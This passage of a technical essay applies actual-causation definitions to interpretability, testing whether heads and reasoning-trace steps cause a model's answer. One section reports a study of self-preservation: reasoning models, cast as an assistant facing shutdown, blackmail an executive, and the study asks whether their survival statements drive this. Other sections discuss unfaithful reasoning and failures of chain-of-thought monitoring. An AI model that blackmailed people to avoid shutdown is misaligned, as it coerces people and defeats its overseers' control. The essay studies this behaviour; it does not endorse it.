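- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, and another value x′ for X, such that the outcome fails to occur when X is set to x′ and the variables in W keep their actual values.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X can be one variable or several. If there are several, each is part of the cause. W, its actual values and x′ together form the witness, the evidence that X is a cause. When W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test.

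In the preemption version of the toy model, T = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1. Removing T alone activates the backup, but AC2 allows a tester to hold B at its actual value of 0. Y is then 0, so T is a cause. R is not a cause, because Y stays at 1 whenever T does. Changing T and R together also makes Y 0, but AC3 excludes the pair because T is enough by itself. R therefore gets no credit under this definition, although Shapley values gave it half.

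Under overdetermination, T = 1 and S = 1. Removing either one while holding the other at its actual value leaves Y at 1, so neither is a cause on its own. Removing both changes Y to 0, so T and S together are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern notes that the things we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

The 2005 version allows W to take values it did not actually have. A tester can set S to 0 and then find that Y depends on T, so T counts as a cause by itself, as does S. The 2005 version adds a condition to exclude idle backups. With the candidate cause present, the outcome must still occur when any of the W variables take their new values and any of the remaining variables return to their actual values. R fails this condition because Y is 0 when T is set to 0 and B is returned to 0.

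| Toy model | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| Idle text | S is a cause | S is a cause |
| Overdetermination | T is a cause, and so is S | T and S together are a cause |
| Preemption | T is a cause | T is a cause |

All versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition agree that a but-for cause is a cause. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe the 2015 version as a but-for test conditional on some fact that actually holds. Their example of why this is useful is a lender whose decision depends on an applicant's gender in two ways, through salary and through perceived reliability. Holding perceived reliability at its actual value isolates the influence through salary.

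### Holding the backup heads still

Researchers can apply the same method inside a network by ablating the name movers while holding the backup heads at their activations from the original run. If the model then no longer predicts the right name, the name movers were a cause of its original answer, and the backup heads held fixed are the witness.

Wang and colleagues' path patching comes close to this. It replaces one head's output with its output on a different sentence, but only along the paths that reach the final logits without passing through another head, so other heads can't respond. Patching each name mover this way greatly reduced the logit difference, whereas ablating them all and letting other heads respond reduced it by 5%. McGrath and colleagues' measure of direct effect goes further by holding every other component at its original value.

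Freezing every other component is easy, but it hides effects that pass through those components. The S-inhibition heads, for example, work mainly by directing the name movers. If a tester removes the S-inhibition heads and freezes the name movers, the name movers still copy "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads seem to have done little. Chinchilla's early layers showed a similar pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. The tester has to freeze the backups but let the intermediate steps change, which requires knowing which components play each role.

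Freezing can also make a component look like a cause when it had no net effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to the answer's score, a late MLP responds by subtracting 3, and another source adds 2. The model gives the answer whenever the total is above 0. Normally, the total is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. Without the head, the MLP has nothing to cancel, and the total is still 2. If the tester removes the head but holds the MLP at −3, the total is −1 and the answer changes.

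Under AC2, the head is a cause of the answer. That is hard to accept, because the head only offset an opposing effect that it had itself triggered. McGrath and colleagues give a similar toy model of exact cancellation and call it erasure. Before treating a dependence found by freezing a component as evidence of use, a tester should therefore check whether that component was an inactive backup or was counteracting the head.

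### Choosing the variables and the replacement

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Without B, the preemption version reduces to Y = T or R, which has the same form as overdetermination. R then becomes part of a cause, although the backup never ran. Halpern and Pearl solved this problem in their Suzy and Billy example by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. In a neural network, a tester must decide whether the variables are layers, heads or neurons. If one layer contains both a main head and its backup, a causal model of whole layers has no separate variable for the backup, so the tester can't hold the backup fixed.

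What counts as a cause also depends on the available alternatives, as Dyrkolbotn shows with an example of two poisoners. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie had the option of giving nothing, her dose is a cause by itself, because Bob would have survived Jane's half dose alone. By AC3, Jane's dose is then not even part of a cause.

Now suppose that Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, while Jane could still have given none. Bob still gets at least a full lethal dose if only one woman's dose changes, but he gets half of one if both change. The two doses together are now a cause and Jane's is part of it, though both women did what they did before. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on options that Julie didn't take. The 2001 and 2005 versions count Jane as a cause even when Julie could have given nothing.

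The choice of ablation can change whether a written step counts as part of a cause. Suppose a silent route adds 1 to an answer's score, a written step adds 0.5, and the model gives the answer if the total is at least 1. Replacing the silent route's output with zero leaves 0.5, so the answer changes and the silent route counts as a cause by itself, without the written step. If the tester instead replaces that output with an average that contributes 0.5, the total is 1 and the answer stays the same. It changes only if the tester also removes the written step, so the step is then part of a cause.

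Ahmad and colleagues show that real ablations vary in strength, because replacing a component's output with zeros or an average changes it by different amounts on different prompts. A tester who reports whether a component is a cause should therefore also report what replaced its output.

### Sampling possible witnesses

Finding a witness can take a lot of computation. To test one head in GPT-2 small, a tester could hold or leave free each of the 143 other heads, which gives 2¹⁴³ possible sets, or about 10⁴³. Halpern shows that the 2015 version is easier to compute than its predecessors, but an exhaustive search is still impossible at this scale.

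*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, from September 2026, randomly samples sets of candidate causes and sets of variables to hold fixed, instead of searching all of them. It then averages how far the results support each candidate, based on whether the outcome persists when the candidate keeps its value and whether the outcome changes when the candidate changes.

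In the preemption version, T scores one half on the second question alone if the four possible sets of variables to hold fixed (none, R alone, B alone, and both) are equally likely, because changing T changes Y only in the two sets that include B. R scores zero, because changing R never changes Y while T is 1. Under overdetermination, changing T alone never changes Y, so it matters that the framework also samples sets of candidates.

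The score can be low when few sets reveal the dependence. If the dependence appeared only when all eight backup heads were frozen, and each sample froze each head independently with probability one half, only one sample in 256 would reveal it. The paper acknowledges that rare cases can take as much computation to find by sampling as by exhaustive search. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause by Halpern's definition. Its experiments covered synthetic models, a dynamical simulation and a deployed valuation model. Applying the score to a language model would still require choosing the variables and their replacement values.

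### When the measurement changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues at Brown University applied a similar test to a reasoning trace by freezing a model's attention. They conclude that editing a number in the trace had itself changed the mechanism they were trying to measure.

The change in the reasoning model differs from the backups in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla, which appeared after researchers had disabled whole heads or layers and largely preserved the output. One wrong digit was enough to trigger the change in the reasoning model, and it also affected whether the model followed its written reasoning, which the test was supposed to measure.

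To help show when the shift happens, Kang and colleagues also changed the digit's representation inside the network, one layer at a time, rather than the digit in the text. The model's output mostly followed the altered number when they intervened in layers 5 to 19, and mostly stayed the same when they intervened earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect inconsistencies in the text, so a change made after those layers is not detected, and that a very late change has little effect because the output has already been determined.

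This resembles the poisoned drink in early preemption, where removing the poison saves the victim only if the backup has already withdrawn. Intervening in the middle layers may work the same way, by changing the number after the model has selected it for use.

Neither experiment supplies an exact witness. The definition requires the backup's actual value in the run under study, but Kang and colleagues took their attention patterns from 20 other sums. Patterns from the unedited run on the same sum would be closer, but they would fix only which positions the model attends to, so its MLPs could still respond to the wrong digit.

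## Removing a sentence that the model writes again

Some backup causes of the answer appear in the trace itself. If a tester deletes a sentence and lets the model continue, the model may write the same thing a few lines later and give the same answer. The deleted sentence then looks unimportant, even if the model used it to reach its original answer.

### Comparing many continuations

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, estimated the importance of each sentence in a trace. They cut the trace just before the sentence and had the model continue 100 times, then cut it just after the sentence and did the same. If the two sets of continuations end in different answers, writing the sentence affected the answer. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on ten competition maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

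When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer before and after each sentence, as truncation does, calculations changed the answers most. When they let the model continue its reasoning to the end, sentences that set out a plan or doubted an earlier step mattered more than calculations did. They point out that an earlier sentence may already have made a necessary calculation inevitable. If a tester removes such a calculation, the model does it again.

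One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts with 20, because each of the five digits stands for four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Suppose a later sentence states this and the model corrects its answer. If a tester removes that sentence, the model might still write the same point a paragraph later in nearly every continuation. This would be preemption, with the replacement sentence as the backup. The answers would hardly change, so the removed sentence would score near zero even though it produced the correction in the original trace.

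Bogdan and colleagues partly guard against this problem by leaving out continuations whose first new sentence means nearly the same as the one they removed. They compare meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. But the removed content can still return in a later sentence.

### Keeping the content out of a blackmail trace

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to keep a sentence's content out of all the later text. In their scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from company emails that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 pm, and that Johnson is having an affair. Alex can send emails, and some models use them to blackmail Johnson.

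For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six groups, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Many traces contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", and the researchers wanted to know whether these statements lead to the blackmail.

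Their basic measure is the one from *Thought Anchors*:

importance(S) = D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

S is the original sentence, and T is the sentence the model writes in its place. A is the outcome when S stays, and A′ is the outcome when the model replaces S. The symbol ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D is the KL divergence, the sum over outcomes of p ln(p/q), where p is an outcome's probability without S and q is its probability with S.

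Their stricter measure, importance++, counts only continuations in which no new sentence repeats the content:

importance++(S) = D[p(A′ | every new sentence ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

To find such continuations, Macar and colleagues search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to S. If that sentence is close enough to count as a repeat, they resample from that point and search again. The resilience of S is the number of rounds that its content survives.

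Suppose a model commits blackmail in 80% of continuations that contain a certain plan and in 20% of those that don't. If a tester removes the plan and the model writes it again in 90% of continuations, the blackmail rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. This is close to the original 80%, so the basic importance is about 0.01. In the continuations where the plan never returns, the blackmail rate is 20%, so importance++ is 0.83.

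In the experiment, self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003; a change in the blackmail rate from 60% to 63% gives about 0.002. Basic importance was similar for all types of sentence, but planning sentences, such as one proposing to email Kyle about exposing his affair, scored noticeably higher on importance++. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail, though the evidence isn't definitive because they studied only the models' text.

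### What keeping the content out can establish

Let T be 1 if the trace contains the original sentence, and let B be 1 if a later sentence has the same content. If the original trace states the content only once, B is 0 in the actual run and becomes 1 only if someone removes the original sentence and the model writes its content again. The tester removes the sentence and keeps its content out of the rest of the trace, which sets T to 0 and holds B at 0. If the outcome changes, T was a cause by the Halpern-Pearl definition, with B = 0 as the witness. The tester doesn't need access to the network's internals, because the backup cause is in the text.

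If the original trace states the content twice, B is 1 in the actual run, and keeping the content out removes both statements. If the outcome then changes, it depended on the two statements together, but the test doesn't show whether the model used the first, the second or both. The tester can check the original trace for such repeats. This check matters most for planning sentences, because models may also tend to repeat content that they readily rewrite.

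Reappearing text doesn't explain the low scores for self-preservation, since that content was easy to keep out. But a backup can have a different meaning from the sentence it replaces. For example, a remark about the 5 pm deadline, which the researchers classify as urgency, might motivate the model in the same way. The prompt also tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing" its goals, and resampling never removes that instruction.

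If the prompt already supplies the motive, stating it again could be a second sufficient cause, in which case neither removing nor adding the statement would make much difference. Macar and colleagues inserted statements about survival, with almost no effect. Their results are good evidence that these models don't need to write about survival to commit blackmail, but weaker evidence that such sentences played no part when the models did write them.

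### Selecting continuations by how they turn out

Holding B at 0 is different from choosing continuations in which B happened to be 0, because whatever kept the content out of those continuations may also have changed their outcome.

Suppose that after the cut, a model takes a cooperative approach in 30% of continuations and a hostile one in 70%. It commits blackmail in 10% of the cooperative continuations and 80% of the hostile ones, whether or not it mentions the deadline. It mentions the deadline in 90% of the hostile continuations and none of the cooperative ones.

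The overall blackmail rate is 59%. In 100 continuations, 37 never mention the deadline, of which 30 are cooperative and 7 are hostile. On average, 3 of the cooperative ones and 5.6 of the hostile ones end in blackmail, which is 8.6 of the 37, or 23%. If a tester simply selected these 37 continuations, importance++ would be 0.26, even though mentioning the deadline has no effect.

The repeated resampling should reduce this bias. When the content returns, Macar and colleagues keep the text before it and have the model continue from there, so a hostile continuation can stay hostile and lose only the mention of the deadline. But each new attempt lets the model change its approach, and the score leaves out continuations in which the content keeps returning. A tester could estimate the remaining bias by applying the procedure to an irrelevant sentence that returns equally often. If keeping that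 sentence out changes the outcome just as much, the score mostly reflects this remaining bias.

### Sentences the model could have written itself

Macar and colleagues also tested the effect of adding sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some of these sentences were on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written them at that point. To get them, the researchers sampled continuations from the model and picked ones with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from the same model in a different context.

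The on-policy sentences changed the final outcome much more, and some types of them eliminated blackmail. The researchers also compared the text just before and after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan.

| Source of inserted sentence | Blackmail: no local effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Competition maths: no local effect |
|---|---|---|---|
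| Model's own continuation at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% |

In the blackmail traces, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones. Most of the difference arose because it more often acknowledged on-policy sentences without changing its plan (21.1% of the time, compared with about 10% for off-policy sentences). On maths problems the pattern reversed, and the model ignored handwritten sentences least. An off-policy edit can therefore understate a trace's influence, but the blackmail results don't show that this happens in arithmetic tests.

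The on-policy sentences may also have worked better because they were more specific. In one trace, the model writes that Kyle's lover might be able to get his passcode, and the on-policy insertion is an objection that this is speculative. A typical off-policy insertion is "But I'm not sure", which gives the model much less to respond to. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need handwritten sentences that address the model's current idea just as directly.

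Models might also ignore off-policy text because they recognise it as foreign, but the evidence is mixed. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) replaced, shortened and added to the traces of four reasoning models. Even when warned that someone might have edited the trace, the models usually detected edits only slightly more often than chance. They were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to other models'. However, when told that a trace contained an inserted irrelevant step, they located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of exam questions.

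A model can also react to an edit without detecting that the text was edited. This may have happened when a wrong digit shifted the attention of Kang and colleagues' model.

### Freezing the later text

A tester can stop the model from rewriting a deleted step by keeping the later text unchanged. *LIFT* compares this method with regeneration. It replaces a step with an irrelevant fact and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. It computes a static score with the original later steps in place and a regenerative score after the model has written those steps again.

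Suppose a shop has three boxes of four pens and sells five pens. A model works out how many are left:

1. 3 × 4 = 12.
2. 12 − 5 = 7.

The model then answers 7. If a tester replaces step 1 with "9 + 6 = 15" but keeps step 2, the model can still copy 7 from step 2. If the probability of 7 falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, the static score is ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.01. If the model instead rewrites step 2 as 15 − 5 = 10, the probability of 7 might fall to 0.02, and the regenerative score would be ln(0.99/0.02) = 3.9.

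Step 1 affected the original answer through step 2, so freezing step 2 blocks the effect that the tester wants to measure, just as freezing the name movers hid the effect of the S-inhibition heads. Regeneration leaves this path open, but the model might calculate 12 again because 15 doesn't fit the question. The regenerative score would then also be near zero.

*LIFT* suggests that a step with a low static score is decorative because later steps override it. In discussing the method, it also offers another explanation, that edits to earlier steps have little effect if the model calculates its answer in the final step. In the pen example, the final step uses the earlier result rather than overriding it.

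Static scores are usually lower than regenerative ones, but not always. Among models fine-tuned only for accuracy, Qwen3-4B had a regenerative score of 0.59 and a static score of 0.30 on GSM8K. Mistral-7B had a regenerative score of 1.04 and a higher static score of 2.05 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. Mistral may often have repaired the trace when it could rewrite the later steps, but this comparison doesn't show why its static score was higher.

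*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides an example of frozen conclusions in a model that acts on files. The researchers changed the words in the model's trace that stated whether a file was locked, but kept its later conclusions. Qwen3-8B had moved the unlocked file in 42 cases, and it still did so in 41 of them after the researchers changed "unlocked" to "locked". The paper notes that this is consistent with the model acting on its retained conclusions or plan. When the researchers instead changed "locked" to "unlocked", the model never moved the file, but the log-probability of moving it rose by 4.2, a substantial effect that the choice of action didn't reveal.

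*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step while leaving the others intact rarely mattered, and attributes this to redundancy. Some of those steps may instead have passed their results to later ones, as in the pen example. Wei and colleagues' AttriCoT can detect such a chain. For example, it could show that removing step 1 makes step 2 less probable and that removing step 2 makes the answer less probable. They also point out that AttriCoT takes less computation than resampling.

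Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane show that an early step can strongly affect the answer when the model writes the rest again. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among invented facts. Replacing one stated result with another changed the final answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Patching the activations at that step without changing the text did so in 76.9%. They conclude that editing text overstates how often models use their stated steps. But they patched one layer at a time, so the model could still get the original result from earlier layers, and the patching figure may be too low.

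### Frozen words and recomputed activations

A model's computation can change even when the words of its trace stay the same. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) explains that when the prompt changes, the network recomputes its activations at every word of the trace while attending to the new prompt. The paper therefore also reuses stored activations from the original trace. The same problem arises when a tester edits an early step and keeps the later ones fixed, because the edit can influence the answer through the activations at the unchanged words.

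Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and chose 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put longer and longer openings of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. Because the network recomputed its activations without seeing the hint, the hint could affect the answer only through the words in those openings.

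Moving more of the trace into a prompt without the hint generally raised the share of hinted answers. The hint could then affect the answer only through the written text, so the text alone could push the model towards the hinted answer. This doesn't show whether the hint acted through the text or directly when it was present. The rise was usually gradual, so deleting any one sentence from such a trace might have little effect even if the sentences together were decisive.

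### Counterfactuals for a model that samples

Resampling also raises the question of what it means to say that a model would have answered differently, since the model can answer differently even when nothing changes. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a simple answer. To find out what might have followed a different prompt, run the model on that prompt. If the actual prompt x produced y, the probability that a different prompt x′ would have produced y′ is

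P(y′ | x′)

The formula doesn't include the actual output y. Each token's probabilities depend on all the text before it, so after the prompt changes, the model draws every later token under conditions that never arose in the actual run. The tokens from that run therefore give no information about the new draws. Beckers proves the result for changes to the prompt. It extends naturally to a change within a trace, because the model continues from a partial trace just as it would from a longer prompt.

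Other researchers keep the random numbers behind the sampling fixed and choose a sampling method that tends to keep the new output close to the actual one. Suppose a model picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability, and changing the prompt leaves those probabilities the same. If the actual output was number 1, their approach is certain to give number 1 again, whereas on Beckers's account the probability of number 1 is still 1 in 1,000. He accepts that a preference for similar outputs is useful for some purposes, but argues that it is a bias added to the model's own behaviour. It also makes it harder to find changes that explain why an output occurred.

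On this view, regenerating the text after an edit samples what might have followed, while keeping the later text fixed is a further intervention. The view supports sampling many continuations, as *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* do, but those samples show how the edit changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, not what caused the output in a particular run.

Suppose a model commits blackmail in half of its continuations whether or not it writes a particular plan, because without that plan it often comes up with another. Writing the plan has no effect on the blackmail rate. But if the model wrote the plan and followed it in a given run, the plan was a cause of the blackmail in that run. To detect this, a tester would have to remove the plan and also keep out the alternative, which never appeared in that run. Importance++ keeps out only repeats of the original plan, so it would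 miss this cause if the alternative had a different meaning.

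## Testing a step with the earlier steps damaged

The text before a step can also contain its backup. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (released October 2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Sun and colleagues allow for this by altering each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute to an answer. Suppose a model has to find the distance between the centres of a triangle's inscribed and circumscribed circles. It can calculate the two radii and put them into Euler's formula. The answer needs both steps, so altering either one changes it. The model might instead get the answer from Euler's formula and then check it with coordinates. Either calculation is enough, so altering the check alone may have no effect on the answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier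 tests, including Lanham and colleagues', can mislabel such a check as unfaithful.

The researchers treat each sentence as a step. Like Gao, they alter a step by shifting its numbers by up to 3, but they delete the step if it contains no numbers. They damage the context, meaning all the steps before the one under test, by shifting its numbers in the same way. They then end the trace right after the tested step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full trace.

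Let p(C, s) be that probability when the context C and the step s are intact, and let C′ and s′ be the altered versions. The True-Thinking Score is

score(s) = ½ × ( |p(C, s) − p(C, s′)| + |p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)| )

The first difference tests necessity and the second tests sufficiency. Suppose altering a check lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.90 in the intact context and from 0.60 to 0.10 in the damaged one. The differences are 0.05 and 0.50, so the score is 0.275. Sufficiency raises this score but lowers Basu and Chakraborty's step-deletion score. Because the score uses absolute differences, a step that makes the answer less probable can also score highly.

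Most steps score very low. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on AIME, a US mathematics competition, the average score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. The revised paper adds much larger models. On MATH, over 30% of steps from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% from Qwen3.6-35B scored at most 0.005.

The title refers to "aha moments", in which a model stops to check its work with a phrase such as "Wait, let me recompute". About 12% of Qwen-2.5's self-checks scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those from Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps decorative and conclude that models often write reasoning that they don't carry out internally.

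### Scoring steps whose role is known

The score is easy to calculate for a step whose role is already known. This table simplifies each probability to 0 or 1.

| Role of the step | Nothing altered | Step altered | Context damaged | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed together with the context | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| Duplicates the context, and the model uses both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
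| Idle backup for the context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
| Used, alongside a complete silent route | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| Used only in later calculations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |

The second row shows the score's main success. The step and the context overdetermine the answer, so altering the step alone shows no effect, but the second test detects the step's contribution.

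A backup step that the model didn't use also scores 0.5. Suppose the model answers from its first calculation and uses the check only if that calculation looks wrong. The check has no effect in the original run, but damaging the context makes the model use it. Shapley values have the same weakness, because if the trace is divided into the context and the step, the score is the step's Shapley value, except that the score takes absolute values.

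In the fourth row, damaging the text leaves the silent route intact, so the model gives the same answer every time. One of the paper's low-scoring examples is a line from a trace that works out 20% of 50% of 80. The model has already reached 8, and in this line it multiplies 0.2 by 0.5 to check that answer. It could probably have found 8 from the question alone, in which case the line would score 0 whether or not the model used it. A tester could find out whether the model needs the trace by asking for the answer without one.

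The last row arises because the test ends the trace right after the step. Suppose the step calculates a radius early in a long solution. If the model can't do the remaining work without writing it out, the final answer is unlikely whether the radius is right or wrong. The step then scores 0, even if the full solution depends on it. The score can therefore miss a necessary step as well as a redundant one.

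This may help explain two of the paper's findings. Later steps score higher on average, as they would if the model could give its answer only near the end. Low scores are also about as common on AIME as on easier problems, which *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* takes as evidence against the idea that harder problems produce more faithful reasoning. But the low scores could have different causes. On easy problems, the model may be able to reach the answer without writing out the steps, while on hard ones it may not yet be able to give an answer when it is prompted for one.

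Damaging the whole context causes another problem when the second derivation has several steps. In the cinema trace, the model could get £52 from steps 1 and 2 or from steps 3 and 4. Step 2 scores 0.5 because it completes the first derivation. Step 4 completes the second but scores 0, because the test damages step 3 along with steps 1 and 2, and step 4 can't restore the answer without step 3. Steps 1 and 3 also score 0. The NESS test counted all four steps as causes.

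A step that is only necessary, or only sufficient, can't score more than 0.5, and a step can score above 0.7 only if both differences are above 0.4. So the 2.3% of steps that score above 0.7 are a much narrower group than the steps that contribute in either of the paper's two ways.

### What a low score shows

A low score means that altering the step hardly changes an immediate answer in either context. The tester has to look at the four probabilities behind the score to see why. If all four are near 1, the model probably has a silent route to the answer. If all four are near 0, the tester has asked for the answer too early. In both cases, the tester can't tell from the score whether the model used the step.

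A low score is much more informative if damaging the context makes a probable answer improbable, whether or not the step is altered. The answer then depends on the context, and the step can't restore the answer when the context is damaged. Zhao and colleagues report this pattern for low-scoring self-checks. Changing the numbers before the check could always turn a right answer into a wrong one, even though the check was intact and might contain enough information to correct the answer.

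In one example, the model calculates that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, then checks this with a more precise calculation and gets 4.14 again. Each sentence of the check scores below 0.005. If damaging the earlier steps changes the answer, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the check was not a second sufficient cause. The damaged steps still contain numbers, which now contradict the check. The model might follow several altered lines over the check, even if it would rely on the check when the earlier calculation is missing. Deleting the earlier steps instead of changing them would test this.

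### Pruning and steering

The revised paper also uses the score to shorten traces. On MATH, their length fell by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper's text describes this as a 66% cut, but 66% is roughly the share that remained. Pruning removes many steps together, so those steps can't substitute for one another as they can when a tester removes one at a time. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the pruned steps, though it may still have used them.

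Zhao and colleagues used steering experiments to look for an internal difference between high- and low-scoring steps. Like Cox and colleagues, they found a direction in the activations by subtracting one average from another. They took the difference between the average activations at the last tokens of steps that scored at least 0.9 and of steps that scored 0, and called it the TrueThinking direction. They then added it to a step's activations, or subtracted it, at one layer at a time.

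In the engagement test, the model gives the right answer even though a step contains an inserted error. The researchers add the direction to that step and count how often the answer becomes wrong. In the disengagement test, an inserted error has made the answer wrong, and they subtract the direction and count how often the right answer returns. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed on MATH, using the most effective layer for each method.

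| Model | Engagement: TrueThinking | Engagement: random direction | Disengagement: TrueThinking | Disengagement: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 49.8 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 14.0 | 5.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| Nemotron (1.5B) | 59.5 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 44.6 |

The researchers extracted the direction from a different set of competition problems, so it isn't specific to MATH. For Qwen-2.5, the results are strong evidence that the direction affects how much a step's content influences the answer. For Llama, steering it to disengage from a step worked little better than steering it in a random direction. Adding the direction also increased the model's attention to the step. When the researchers added it to low-scoring self-checks that followed a damaged context, it restored the right answer in up to 52% of cases. The information in those checks was therefore available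 to the model, but the model had not used it without steering.

No one can directly observe whether a model thinks through a step, so the paper proposes using steering to validate scores like this one indirectly. By this measure, adding the second test improves the score. Directions based on the full score changed 38.0% and 62.5% of answers in the two steering tests on MATH, compared with 10.0% and 41.6% for directions based on necessity alone.

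This supports using the score to find influential steps, but it doesn't show that low-scoring steps were unused. For a step to score 0.9, both differences must be at least 0.8. Such a step largely determines the answer whatever the earlier text says, as a plain statement of the final result might. Ordinary duplicates score 0.5, so they aren't used to define the direction. The engagement test also starts with errors that the model overrode, and Kang and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can override a wrong number where it would have used the right one.

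### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from June 2025, starts from definitions by Judea Pearl. Its measure of sufficiency concerns the whole trace, but its measure of necessity concerns a single step. Given that the trace led to the right answer, the probability of necessity is the chance that the answer would have been wrong if a faulty step had replaced the original and the model had rewritten everything after it. A third quantity combines the two:

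PNS = P(right with the original trace, and wrong with the replacement)

If the original trace is certain to give the right answer, this simplifies to

PNS = 1 − P(right with the replacement)

If a model replaces a step and continues ten times, and nine of the continuations are right, the step's PNS is 0.1. The paper's algorithm works through the trace in order and keeps only steps whose PNS exceeds a chosen threshold. In practice, another model judges each continuation on its logic as well as its answer.

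The simplified formula doesn't test whether a step is sufficient by itself, so a step that duplicates earlier ones has a PNS of 0 even if the model used it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* similarly criticizes the method for corresponding to the intact-context half of the paper's own score. Unlike that half, the method lets the model finish its reasoning after the replacement, so it can detect a step that matters only through later calculations. Like Macar and colleagues' method, it also requires the new steps to differ in meaning from the old ones.

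Pruning by PNS cut QwQ-32B-Preview's traces on GSM8K from 356 to 59 tokens on average, while accuracy rose from 93.3% to 97.9%. It cut DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME from 3,053 to 1,639 tokens, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 92.6%. The algorithm has access to the correct answers, so the gains in accuracy are less impressive than the savings in length. In both cases a different model wrote the replacement steps, so the results show which steps that model needed, and QwQ or R1 may have needed different ones.

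The researchers then fine-tuned small models on 1,229 pruned traces. The benefits over training on the unpruned versions were uneven. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, pruning cut the average output length on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, from 1,457 to 912 tokens, but lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 78.2%. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, it halved the length and raised accuracy from 59.8% to 86.7%.

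Necessity is the right measure for this purpose, because a shorter trace can leave out a step that the model used but didn't need.

### Causes in a context

The True-Thinking Score averages a step's effects in two contexts. Some philosophers hold that causal claims depend on a context. Peter Menzies treats a cause as something that makes a difference relative to a context. As Halpern and Hitchcock describe it, his approach starts from how a system behaves by default if nothing disturbs it. In Newtonian physics, for example, a moving body keeps its speed and direction by default. Menzies ranks possible situations, and his ranking affects which counterfactual claims are true.

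On this approach, whether a duplicate step made a difference depends on whether we take the earlier steps as sound or damaged. It made a difference only if we take them as damaged, so the average of 0.5 doesn't describe either case.

Halpern and Hitchcock leave those claims to the structural equations, and use a normality ranking only to determine which situations count when someone picks out causes. They add a condition to the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition. The situation that reveals the dependence, in which the candidate cause is changed and the outcome doesn't occur, must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Normality can reflect how often something happens, or a moral, legal or functional standard. Two situations can be impossible to rank if each is more normal than the other in some respect.

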